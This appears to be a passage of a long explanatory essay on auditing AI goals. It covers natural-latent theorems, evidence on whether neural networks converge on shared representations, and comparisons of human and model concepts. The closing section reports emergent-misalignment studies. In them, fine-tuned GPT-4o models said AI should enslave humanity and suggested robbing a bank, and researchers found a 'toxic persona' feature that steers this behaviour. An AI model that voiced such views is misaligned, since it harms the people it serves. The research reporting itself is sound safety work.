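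An audit can work even if the AI's referent isn't fully natural. The first half of the proof uses only the redundancy of Alice's latent, so people could read a goal such as "keep the gas above 50°C", whose variable doesn't mediate anything. The human concepts do have to mediate, which means they must account for everything the two parts of the world have in common. Outside simple physical systems, people often don't have such concepts. For example, two patients with the same disease may resemble each other in many ways that no doctor can explain.

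The theorem has no bearing on whether training produces the goal "honest" or "looks honest to a rater", which may be equally natural concepts.

### What if the AI predicts better?

The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob make identical predictions about X₁ and X₂, though they can disagree about everything else. An AI that predicts better than humans will break this assumption somewhere, quite possibly in the areas where people most want its help.

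Suppose the gas contains a trace of some contaminant that faintly affects the motion of molecules in both chunks. People haven't noticed it and think the chunks are independent given the temperature. The AI has noticed it and uses the level of contamination to predict one chunk from the other. The AI can infer that level from either chunk, so the level is redundant in the AI's model, and together with the temperature, it mediates between the chunks. Yet it is not a function of temperature, which is the only concept people have for this gas. The theorem doesn't apply here because the AI's predictions differ from people's.

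Wentworth has acknowledged that the theorems don't always hold when the agents agree only approximately. A small difference in predictions could therefore cause more than a small error in translation, even on the many subjects where people predict almost as well as an AI. He says that another version does better. It uses Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computable explanation and gives more weight to shorter ones.

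The same theorem also gives some reason to expect natural concepts to survive changes in a world model. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use natural latents so that their concepts carry over to later theories. If an old theory predicted certain observations correctly, and a new theory has latents that explain everything those observations have in common, then the new latents determine any natural latent of the old theory. Similarly, if an AI's goal refers to a natural latent and the AI then learns more about the world, its new concepts will still determine the old one as long as its predictions about the original observations stay the same. An auditor's dictionary might therefore last longer for natural concepts than for others, although the AI's goal could still come to refer to something new.

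### A translation may exist and be useless

The theorem's conclusion is about information, and Chan and colleagues argue that information is not enough. Their example is a one-way permutation, a way of scrambling a value that is easy to carry out but practically impossible to reverse. Each original has its own scrambled form, so the scrambled value contains exactly the same information as the original. By the theorem's measure, someone who has the scrambled value has no uncertainty about the original, even though they can't recover it in practice.

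An AI could therefore store the temperature in scrambled form and still satisfy the theorem. There is no obvious reason why training would produce this scrambling, but ordinary networks are already hard to read without it. Wentworth agreed entirely with this criticism when it appeared and said that he was now working mainly on how minds encode their concepts, but the 2025 theorem still doesn't cover encoding.

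The theorem can show that the uncertainty H(AI's latent | human latent) is zero, which means that some rule computes the AI's latent from the human one. But it doesn't limit how long that rule is or how hard it is to find, which is an important gap for anyone estimating how much work an audit takes. The rule might be a single line or a table with billions of entries. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents who want to communicate still have to find out which words refer to which latents, and over which parts of the world.

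### Do the parts come from the world or the observer?

Alice and Bob also have to divide the world into the same X₁ and X₂. Chan and colleagues show why this matters with two particles on a line that are always on the same side of zero. If X₁ and X₂ are the particles' positions, the side is redundant because either position reveals it. But physicists often describe such a pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. Only the centre of mass reveals the side, so the side is no longer redundant, even though the particles haven't changed.

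Wentworth replied that physics makes one division strongly preferable, because things interact directly only with what is near them. A variable that mixed the states of five distant places would be odd, and an agent's senses wouldn't normally mix them either. One reviewer was not convinced, because describing many particles by their centre of mass and their displacements from it also seems reasonable. Wentworth's answer is plausible for gears and gases, which have obvious pieces, but it is less clear how an AI would divide up a company or a friendship. An AI that receives data through millions of sensors at once might not divide even physical objects as people do.

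Some earlier criticism matters less now. Several of the first results held only in an infinite limit. For example, the telephone theorem is about information passing through a long chain of stages, as in the children's game. In the limit, the only information that still helps predict later stages is information that passes along perfectly. But most of what people care about is only a finite distance away. A gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away, even if no trace of it ever reaches another galaxy. One critic asked what a theorem about infinitely many variables could show about windows, since there are only finitely many of them. Wentworth accepted the general point, and the 2025 theorem largely addresses it because it works for just two variables and gives its error in bits.

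A related objection, which has lasted better, is that the theorems show what follows if natural latents exist but don't explain how often they do. Another early result assumed that a system had a small summary, and Wentworth conceded in discussion that the lack of an explanation for when such summaries exist was a big gap. He had also once described abstractability as "basically proven", but when Chan and colleagues objected that the theorems didn't show the summaries were small, he agreed that he had been overexcited.

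There may also be too many natural latents. The features that dogs share could form one, but so could the features that grey dogs share, or grey dogs with three legs. A thousand dogs make 2^1000 possible groups, and no mind could have a concept for each of them. Which concepts a mind learns may depend on its design, its training and what it is trying to do. This seems to me the most worrying theoretical objection for an audit, because an AI and a person could have different concepts even if all of them were natural.

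### The argument from physics

Other critics doubt that the world favours particular concepts even in the case of a gas. They point out that the standard definition of entropy depends on how finely one divides up the possible states of the molecules, and that classical physics doesn't determine how finely to do it. They also note that temperature has no single microscopic basis. Radiation inside an oven can have a temperature, just as a gas can, but the temperature of radiation isn't the average energy of moving molecules.

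Neither point weakens the example much. Using smaller cells of equal size adds a constant to the entropy of a classical gas but doesn't change its temperature. And two agents can agree on an oven's temperature without agreeing on what temperature ultimately is.

The critics have a stronger argument when they say that good concepts depend on scale. Physics has different theories for different scales, and often one doesn't turn smoothly into another as the scale changes. Treating light as rays, for example, predicts infinite brightness where the rays come to a focus, while treating it as waves predicts finite brightness and a pattern of fringes. The fringes appear only when the wavelength is short but not zero, and explaining them takes ideas from both theories. A mind that had learned only about rays would not arrive at these patterns by refining its concepts. An AI that worked mainly at the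 scale of proteins or galaxies might likewise form concepts that are natural there and have no everyday equivalent. The theory of natural latents allows for this, since it defines them relative to particular parts of the world, but this dependence on scale makes a single shared list of concepts less likely.

The same critics explain the similarities between human and AI concepts more simply, by pointing out that current AIs learn from data that people made. Cameras record roughly the wavelengths that human eyes can see, and people decide what to photograph and write about. Networks that learn from this data might all acquire a concept of cars because people photograph and write about cars so often, even if nothing in nature favors that concept. Which explanation is right may not matter much for auditing a system trained on human data, as long as the concepts match, but it matters a great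 deal for predicting whether they will still match once AIs learn mainly from their own experiments or from simulations that no person has looked at.

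## Do neural networks converge on the same representations?

Separately trained neural networks agree far more often than chance about which inputs are similar, and more capable networks tend to agree more. They agree less about exactly how similar those inputs are, and the main tool for picking out individual concepts finds a different set each time researchers run it. The evidence that networks organize inputs in broadly similar ways is therefore stronger than the evidence that they share the same individual concepts.

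A network's representation of an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, is the list of numbers that the input produces inside the network. We can think of this list as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Representational convergence is the claim that training leads different networks to arrange the same inputs in similar ways.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

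The best-known version of the claim comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Huh, Cheung and colleagues. They proposed that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of objects. In the analogy, photographs and text are two sets of shadows cast by the same world, and a network that learns enough from either should arrive at the same model of that world.

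Huh and colleagues compared networks by checking whether each item has the same nearest neighbours in both, because each network has its own coordinates and the raw numbers can't be compared directly. Suppose we give two networks the words "dog", "wolf", "cat", "car" and "bus", and find the nearest other word to each. In both networks, "dog" is nearest to "wolf" and to "cat", and "car" and "bus" are nearest to each other. But the nearest word to "dog" is "wolf" in the first network and "cat" in the second. The networks agree on four of the five words, so they score 0.8. If the second network had arranged the words at random, the expected score would be 0.25, since each word has four possible neighbours. With n items and k neighbours for each, the expected score by chance is k/(n − 1).

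In a comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more alike on this measure. Huh and colleagues then compared vision models with language models, using Wikipedia images and their captions. When two images were neighbours in a vision model, their captions were more often neighbours in language models that were better at predicting text.

The highest score was only 0.16, however, which means that the two models shared between one and two of each item's ten neighbours on average. That is still far above chance, which is about 0.01 for 1,024 pairs of images and captions. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 was noise or a real difference. Some of it probably reflects what captions leave out, because more detailed captions raised the score.

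They gave three reasons to expect convergence. A network that has to do many tasks has fewer workable representations to choose from, a larger network is more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also worked out an idealised case, in which a network learns to tell whether two observations, a and b, occurred close together. Its best representation makes their similarity (the inner product of their vectors) equal to

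log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

plus a constant. If dogs and leads appear together eight times as often as they would by chance, the logarithm is about 2.1. Now suppose every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and no two events produce the same ones. The probabilities are then the same for pictures as for sentences, so both kinds of network learn the same similarities.

Real captions don't meet that condition, since many photographs fit the words "a dog on a beach". The theory also predicts that the similarities themselves will match, but later work has found much less evidence of that than of shared neighbours.

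### Larger networks can score higher by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that a network's size can inflate its similarity scores in two ways.

The first involves width, the number of dimensions in a representation. It mainly affects measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which makes a table for each network of the similarities between every pair of inputs. CKA treats each table as a list of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists, so proportional tables score 1. Suppose two networks produce only independent random numbers, 4,096 for each of 1,024 inputs. Random directions in so many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so in both tables each input resembles only itself, which makes the tables look alike and gives a score of about 0.8. For pure noise of width d on n inputs, the score is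 roughly d/(d + n). Real networks are far from pure noise, so their scores are usually less inflated, but the effect still makes wider networks look more alike.

The second involves depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two networks with 30 layers each give 900 chances to find a high score.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs so that captions no longer belonged to their images, and repeated the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best layers. They took the score that only 5 per cent of shuffled comparisons exceeded, τ, as the new zero:

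calibrated score = max( (score − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 ).

A raw score of 0.85 thus becomes 0.25 if τ is 0.80.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour measure stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on local neighbourhoods but not on a global geometry, and named this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

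*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), by Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, disputes the explanation about width. It argues that real representations are too structured to behave like random numbers, and that wider networks may actually be more alike because they have room to store features with less interference. This could partly explain why wide networks score higher. But it doesn't undermine the calibration, because shuffling the captions leaves each network's structure intact and removes only the link between the two networks.

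### Who is near whom, and how near

The contrast between local and global agreement may be misleading, because the two kinds of measure also differ in the information they use. The nearest-neighbour measure depends only on which items are close, while CKA depends on numerical similarities. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences, using the same number and kinds of model pairs as Gröger and colleagues.

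A global measure that ignores distances compares the shortest set of links connecting all the items in each network. In the toy example, both networks link "dog" to "wolf", "dog" to "cat" and "car" to "bus". The link between the animals and the vehicles might be "dog" to "car" in one network and "cat" to "bus" in the other, so the networks would share three links out of four. On the real models, this measure stayed above chance for all 204 pairs after calibration and generally rose with capability, much as the nearest-neighbour measure did.

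The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968. This suggests that agreement extends beyond neighbourhoods, but it is a weak test of global structure because the shortest network consists largely of links between nearest neighbours. That network always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, so at least 512 of the 1,023 links among 1,024 items are local.

The experiment on distances is more useful. You and colleagues kept the shared neighbours and links but gave each one less credit the more its length differed between the two networks. After rescaling the distances, they set the credit to exp(−|log(distance in A / distance in B)| / τ), where τ is a tolerance, not the threshold in the calibration formula.

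| Tolerance τ | Credit if distances differ by 10% | Nearest-neighbour score kept | Shortest-network score kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The first two rows are roughly what we would see if distances typically differed by 10 to 20 per cent. That is fairly close agreement, which readers could easily miss if they were told only that distances "fail to converge". But the tendency for more capable models to agree more also faded as the tolerance became stricter.

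Gröger et al. and You et al. disagree about whether convergence is only local, but both find that networks' representations match better on which items are related than on the exact distances between them. The two studies aren't independent evidence for this, since they used the same benchmark and largely the same families of models.

### Does training make networks more alike?

Two networks can also have a high similarity score before either has learned anything. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave language models from eight families 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. As a baseline, they compared versions with random weights. These untrained networks had an average similarity score (CKA) of 0.864, while the trained ones had 0.612. They concluded that much of the apparent convergence comes from shared architecture, and that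 training makes networks less similar.

The CKA figures are weak evidence because they are uncalibrated. Pure noise of width 4,096 on 800 inputs would score about 0.84. The 0.612 figure is also hard to interpret, since most of the paper's other averages for trained models are between 0.83 and 0.95, and the main text gives no reason for the difference. The difference may come from including late layers, where agreement was much lower.

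However, untrained networks also scored higher on the nearest-neighbour measure, at 0.592 compared with 0.435 for trained ones, and chance on that measure is only about 0.006. A network with random weights still tends to give similar inputs similar positions. Two untrained networks could therefore both place two questions close together because the questions share words or a format, without either network having a concept of what the questions are about.

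Other experiments found that training increased agreement. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small world models on five simulated tasks, such as navigating a maze and manipulating a rope. Each model had a fixed image encoder and a predictor that learned to forecast what would happen next. After one pass through the training data, the predictors usually agreed less than the encoders that fed them. By the tenth pass, agreement had often risen again, especially among models whose encoders were transformers, the architecture behind most language models.

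Predictors that used ResNet, an older kind of image network, did not clearly converge with the others. They also planned badly on several tasks, which could explain the difference there. But in the maze task, the ResNet model succeeded 76 per cent of the time, slightly more often than three of the four DINOv2 models, and still had the least similar representations. Architecture therefore seems to affect representations even when models perform about equally well.

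Similarity also depends on which layers are compared. Usama and Chang divided each model at the layer where they could first predict, better than chance, whether its answer would be correct. Average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Models were also more alike on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on those that most solved (0.830), although the reverse was true for mathematics. High similarity can therefore mean that networks encode a question similarly or fail in similar ways, rather than that they reason alike.

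### Carrying words from one network to another

Most of these measures compare whole inputs, but an auditor wants to know about particular concepts. Murphy and Brostow (2026) came closer to this in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* by comparing individual words. For each word, they calculated the direction of change in a model's internal activity that would most increase the model's tendency to produce that word. They then compared how 23 language models arranged these directions for 1,456 words.

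A version of CKA that corrects for the inflation gives unrelated networks a score of about zero. By this measure, agreement between models from different families rose from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.78 in late layers. Models that kept their trained output vectors but had random layers in place of the learned ones scored 0.57, so here training did make the networks more alike. Removing the effect of simple statistics about which words occur together left a score of 0.72.

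The rise with depth may be compatible with Usama and Chang's finding that late layers diverge, because the two studies measured different things. Murphy and Brostow measured directions defined by the words a model can produce, which late layers have to handle in any case, whereas Usama and Chang measured a model's whole state as it worked on a problem. Two models could use "dog" in much the same way and still reach their answers differently.

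Murphy and Brostow also tested whether they could transfer a word's direction from one model to another. They used some words to find a rotation that lined up two models' directions, then applied it to words they had left out. In one experiment, they took the direction from "dog" to "elephant" in Llama-3.1-8B, which had learned only from text, and added its rotated version to the image representation in Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about pictures. Qwen then reported an elephant where the photograph showed a dog. In tests with various pairs of objects, they changed the representation of only half of an image, and the model reported the new object in that half alone 92 per cent of the time.

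Transfer to image classifiers that had never seen text was much weaker. A rotated direction from a language model had only 23 per cent of the effect of the classifier's own direction, and about two-thirds of that effect also applied to closely related categories. The intended category rose more than all of these related categories in 47 per cent of tests, compared with 29 per cent by chance. So the rotated direction led to roughly the right part of the classifier's space, but often not to the right category within it.

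### Translating without paired examples

To find their rotation, Murphy and Brostow needed words they could identify in both models. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did not need such pairs. Their method, vec2vec, uses text embeddings, which are representations that search engines and similar systems use to find passages with related meanings. It takes one set of embeddings from each of two models, made from different passages, without any information about which embeddings correspond.

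It learns to translate both sets into a common space and back. One part of the training rewards translations that look like real embeddings from the target model. Another requires an embedding translated there and back to end up where it started, and a third preserves the distances between embeddings. If the two networks arranged texts in unrelated ways, nothing in this training would lead to the correct correspondence.

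For passages similar to the training data, vec2vec's translated embedding was closest to the correct target, out of 8,192 candidates, between 82 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the pair of models. Some pairs were easy because their embeddings already matched without translation, but vec2vec also worked on pairs whose untranslated embeddings did no better than guessing.

The translation method was much less reliable on medical records. When translating from a model called Granite to one called GTE, it found the correct target for 95 per cent of passages like those in training, but for only 8 per cent of the records. The average cosine similarity between translation and target fell only from 0.87 to 0.85, so checking that average alone would not have revealed the problem. The translations were still close to their targets, but medical records resemble one another so closely that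 this was no longer enough to tell them apart.

### Do sparse autoencoders find the same features twice?

A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature would stand for one concept, and the full set would be the dictionary an auditor needs.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They matched features across autoencoders to maximise similarity, and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder vectors, which detect the features, and the decoder vectors, which write them. Two autoencoders trained on a small model, Pythia 160M, shared 42 per cent of their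 roughly 33,000 features. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, the share was 30 per cent.

Running the method more times helped only a little. With nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in each still appeared in none of the other eight. Many of the unmatched features were understandable. For example, two autoencoders had a feature for percentage signs, but only one had a close match for a feature that detected abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. An older autoencoder design gave more repeatable results, while adding features made results less repeatable.

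*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, makes this look less serious. They found that the features that reappear across seeds carry most of the information needed to reconstruct a model's activity and predict its output. The unstable ones have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare details of wording. Even these reflect something repeatable, because different runs can find the same small group of dimensions but divide it into different features. An auditor could then get different lists of concepts from the same information, as with the gear's speed and temperature.

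Good performance doesn't guarantee a repeatable dictionary of features either. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that autoencoders can behave similarly without containing the same features.

Testing whether two different models have the same features is harder still. If two autoencoder runs on one model share only 30 per cent of their features, a low match between models might be due to the autoencoders. Bangachev and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing which inputs had similar sets of features, without matching the features one by one. Different models often matched more closely on this measure than on their original representations. That supports the idea that networks represent inputs by similar attributes, but two models could match on which inputs are alike while dividing the attributes differently.

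They also found more agreement about common words than about rare ones. The disagreement seemed to shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of a word's frequency, as random error does when a sample grows. If so, a word 100 times rarer would have about ten times the disagreement. Low-frequency features and rare words are minor problems when describing a model's typical behaviour, but an auditor may care most about a concept that matters only in rare situations.

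### Reusing a dictionary in an audit

These results make it plausible that auditors could reuse work from one language model when auditing another. Once they had worked out what many directions mean in the first model, they could use familiar words to align it with the second and then transfer the other meanings. Murphy and Brostow's rotation already does this approximately for single words. This would save a lot of effort if most of the work in an audit were finding out what the directions mean.

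The auditor would still have to check the particular concept the goal refers to. Two networks can both place "honest" near "truthful" and "sincere" but differ in how they classify a statement that is literally true but meant to mislead. Similarity scores average over many inputs, so differences on a few unusual inputs would barely affect them. As with the medical records, a translation can be close on average and still pick out the wrong item.

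*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), by Landau and Keren, raises a problem like that of Fodor's frog. If an internal state responds both to dogs and to badly lit horses, finding the same state in a second network doesn't show what it represents, because both networks may respond to the horses. Landau and Keren suggest looking at how the rest of the system uses the state, which an auditor would have to do anyway.

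Shared human data could explain why networks resemble one another, as well as why AI concepts resemble human ones. Twenty-three language models trained on overlapping collections of human writing do not provide 23 independent pieces of evidence about how the world divides into categories. Usama and Chang cite work that identifies overlap in data and tasks as a cause of similarity. Murphy and Brostow's control for word statistics rules out only a simple version of this explanation, since two models can learn far more from the same texts than which words occur together.

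The image classifiers were never trained on text, but they learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories that people had chosen. Vision models trained without labels did not align with language models on the same test, although they did on tests of their ordinary activity. Even Li and colleagues' world models, which learned from simulated mazes and ropes, received their input through encoders already trained on ordinary images. Agreement between today's models is therefore weak evidence about minds in general. A better test would compare networks that learned about the same world from separate data that people had neither selected nor labelled.

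## Do AI systems form the concepts that people use?

For everyday objects, AI systems form broad categories much like people's, but they often differ on finer distinctions and can reach the same answers in a different way. There is much less evidence about whether they share people's concepts of honesty, harm, consent and welfare, which an AI's goal would be likely to refer to. Agreement between networks doesn't show that they share people's concepts, because the networks could all have a concept that no person has, so an auditor needs to compare them with people directly.

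### How an odd-one-out task reveals concepts

The largest comparisons use a task from cognitive psychology in which a person or a model sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. Nobody defines "like", so the third object sets the context. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), an early account of the method, gives the example of a tomato and milk. They go together if the third object is a table, since both are food, but perhaps not if it is wine, because milk is more like wine than like a tomato.

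To work out the concepts behind such choices, a program gives every object a score on each of a number of dimensions. It treats the similarity of two objects, i and j, as the sum of the products of their scores, x_i · x_j. The chance that someone picks k as the odd one out is then

exp(x_i · x_j) / [exp(x_i · x_j) + exp(x_i · x_k) + exp(x_j · x_k)].

The program starts with random scores and adjusts them until the formula predicts people's choices as accurately as possible. Suppose it ends up with three dimensions, on which a tomato scores (2, 0, 0), milk and wine both score (1, 2, 0), and a table scores (0, 0, 2). The similarity of tomato and milk is 2, whatever the third object is. If the third object is the table, the other two similarities are zero, and the formula predicts that people will pick the table as the odd one out 79 per cent of the time. If it is wine, the similarity of milk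 and wine is 5, and the formula predicts that people will pick the tomato 91 per cent of the time.

Researchers, not the program, name these dimensions "food", "drink" and "furniture", after looking at the objects that score highest on each. They also require scores to be zero or positive, and push most of them towards zero. Without such rules, they could rotate all the scores together and get different dimensions, each a mixture of the old ones, that predict exactly the same choices. The neat separation between dimensions therefore comes partly from the method.

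### Comparing people and models on objects

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave this task to GPT-3.5, using written descriptions of the objects, and to Gemini Pro Vision, using photographs. The 1,854 objects make about 1.06 billion possible sets of three, so the researchers used 4.7 million sets that 12,340 people had already judged online.

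The researchers kept 66 dimensions for each model, to match the number that earlier work had found for people. Of these, 31 of GPT-3.5's and 42 of Gemini's correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension. That is a fairly low threshold, since two dimensions with a correlation of 0.4 share only 16 per cent of their variance, but many of the matches were much closer. People and both models had dimensions for animals, food, vehicles and electronics. People also had dimensions for red, white and black, which the models lacked. GPT-3.5 had separate dimensions for wild animals and livestock, and for frozen treats and hot drinks, where people had broader ones.

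Differences like the last two need not matter much to an auditor, because people who don't spontaneously sort animals into wild and farmed still understand the distinction as soon as someone points it out.

A bigger problem is that an audit has to read a model's internal activity, and Du and colleagues had only answers from GPT-3.5 and Gemini. They checked whether answers and internal activity agreed in two open models. For Qwen2-VL, the similarities implied by its answers correlated with people's at 0.70, while those implied by its internal activity correlated at 0.42. The gap may be partly because they took the activity from the part of Qwen that processes images, before the language part had used it. For Llama 3.1, the two correlations were almost the same, at 0.51 and 0.49.

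The answer can also depend on which task is used to measure concepts. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), people's concepts had much the same structure whether they listed features, picked the odd one out or rated pairs for similarity. The language model's feature lists and odd-one-out choices accounted for 69 to 89 per cent of the variance in the human data, but its ratings of pairs accounted for only 14 to 51 per cent. Newer models may be more consistent, but the result is a reason not to rely on a single task.

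In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) relied only on the internal activity of VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. They used the similarity of its responses to 24,102 photographs to infer which image it would have picked as the odd one out in each of 20 million sets of three. Its overall pattern of similarities had a correlation of 0.55 with people's.

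One of the network's dimensions seemed to stand for animals. The usual checks supported names of this kind. Heat maps highlighted sensible parts of the photographs, and images that a program generated to score highly on a dimension generally fitted its name. But when Mahner and colleagues compared the animal dimension with the human one, they found that some animals scored very low on the network's version, while some cages and mesh scored high. An auditor who looked only at the top-scoring images would have labelled the dimension "animal" and missed this mismatch.

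They also found that people and the network often made the same choice for different reasons. People relied mainly on what objects are or what they are for, while the network relied more on how they look. Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction Alignment*, found a similar pattern in an image classifier's mistakes. Most of them followed visual properties such as colour, whereas a classifier that organised things as people do would tend to confuse an apple with another fruit.

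### Broad categories match better than fine distinctions

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared more than 40 language models with human categories from classic psychology experiments of the 1970s, using 1,049 items in 34 categories such as furniture and birds. They used a standard algorithm to cluster each model's representations of the items, then scored how well the clusters matched the human categories, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. The models typically scored about 0.55 at their best layer. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size.

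The models did much worse on typicality. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so Shani and colleagues tested whether the models' representation of "bird" was closer to "robin" than to "penguin". For most models, the correlation between closeness and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2. These representations came from the input layer, before the model had used any context, so the test may have missed what models compute later. But the correlation was generally even weaker at the layer that separated the categories best.

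Shani and colleagues explain the difference in terms of compression. They score a set of categories by

L = I(X; C) + β × spread,

where a lower score is better. I(X; C) is how much the category tells you about which item you have. If eight items form two groups of four, for example, knowing the group takes you from eight possibilities to four, which is one bit. Spread measures how far a category's members lie from its centre, and β sets how much that counts. The models' clusters always scored better than human categories, from which Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress more aggressively and lose nuance that people keep.

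I doubt this comparison shows much. The clustering algorithm picks clusters that keep the spread small, whereas people formed their categories for other purposes, so the clusters would probably have scored better anyway. The direct results on categories and typicality are more useful. They suggest that an auditor could trust a match to "bird" more than a match to everything people think about birds.

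AI systems may match people better on concepts that people don't learn mainly through their senses. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared how people and language models rated about 4,442 words in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. Models that had learned only from text matched people on features unrelated to the senses or movement, but not on features that depend on them. This is mildly encouraging for a concept such as honesty, although rating the word's features is not the same as judging which actions are honest.

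### Comparisons with brain recordings

Researchers also compare models with brains directly. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 such studies that used fMRI scans, which track blood flow in the brain. In 22 of them, researchers gave people and a model the same stories or images, then fitted a linear formula to predict each small brain region's response from the model's internal activity. The correlation between predicted and actual responses is the model's "brain score".

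Larger models usually get higher brain scores, but the reason is uncertain. The review describes work by Lin and colleagues in which the advantage shrank or reversed after they accounted for larger models having more dimensions. Another group found that models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, scored nearly as high as models trained on billions.

Du and colleagues also compared their object dimensions with brain recordings. By one measure, Gemini's dimensions matched the pattern of brain responses about 85 per cent as well as dimensions derived from people's choices did, and GPT-3.5's matched it about 60 per cent as well.

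A high brain score is weaker evidence of shared concepts than it may seem, because the fitted formula can combine many parts of a model's activity. The model may contain the information without having a separate variable for it, just as an AI may store the temperature of a gas inside a much larger record of its molecules.

Only one of the 25 studies concerned moral judgement. Its researchers fine-tuned (trained further) several small language models, either on moral reasoning or on brain recordings. Neither kind of training consistently made the models more like the brain or better at the moral task.

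### Honesty, harm and consent

The large object studies leave out moral concepts almost completely. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) lists the 66 dimensions behind people's judgements of objects, such as metallic, food-related, tubular and orange. Of these, the one closest to a moral concept is probably "weapon-related or danger-related".

That is hardly surprising, since the people were looking at photographs of objects. But a photograph of a surgeon at work looks the same whether or not the patient agreed to the operation. To test for a concept of consent, researchers could use short descriptions of events. For example, they could ask which is the odd one out among a surgeon who operates without asking, a surgeon who asks first, and a landlord who enters a flat without asking. Someone thinking about medicine would pick the landlord, while someone thinking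 about consent would pick the surgeon who asked. Thousands of comparisons like this could show whether a model has a dimension for consent and which events score highly on it.

Tests that only ask a model for moral verdicts are less informative because, as with VGG-16, a network can make the same choices as people for different reasons, and the difference may appear only in unfamiliar cases.

### When narrow training makes a model broadly bad

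The most useful evidence about moral concepts comes from experiments with a different purpose. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary (2026), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave bad answers, such as that AI should enslave humanity, to about 20 per cent of a set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

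*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) reports that models trained to write insecure code also misbehaved in unrelated ways, such as saying that AI should enslave humanity. This broad misconduct did not appear when the training examples gave a harmless reason for the insecure code, such as a class on computer security. The models seem to have learned something closer to bad intent than a specific link between insecure code and enslaving humanity.

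*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) investigates what inside GPT-4o causes this effect. The researchers first reproduced it by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. They then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the model's activity before and after training, and tested the 1,000 most promising features by turning each one up.

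A feature labeled "toxic persona" had the greatest effect. In ordinary text, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o behave badly, and turning it down made the misaligned models behave better. The increase in this feature also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the well-behaved ones in the experiments.

Wang and colleagues describe a simpler method that Soligo and colleagues used to reach a similar result. Soligo's group averaged a misaligned model's internal activity over its bad answers and over its good ones, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. Adding this direction to a well-behaved model made it misaligned, and removing it from various misaligned models made them behave better. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* also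 reports that training on different harmful tasks changed models' parameters in similar ways.

In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave badly in only one area by adding a penalty for changing its other behaviour. Without such a penalty, training tends to make the model behave badly in general. This general solution fitted the training data better than the narrow one and was less sensitive to small disturbances. It also had more influence on how the model handled text like that in its original training, which suggests it used something already important in the model.

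### Did training pick an existing moral concept?

These results fit the idea that training can select a concept the model already has. The fine-tuning data contained bad code or bad advice and nothing about enslaving humanity, so the model must have learned the link between them in earlier training. Wang and colleagues' autoencoder had learned its features from GPT-4o's activity on ordinary text, before any of the fine-tuning. People would recognise the link too, because a malicious person might be behind flawed code, dangerous medical advice and a wish to rule the world, which otherwise have little in common.

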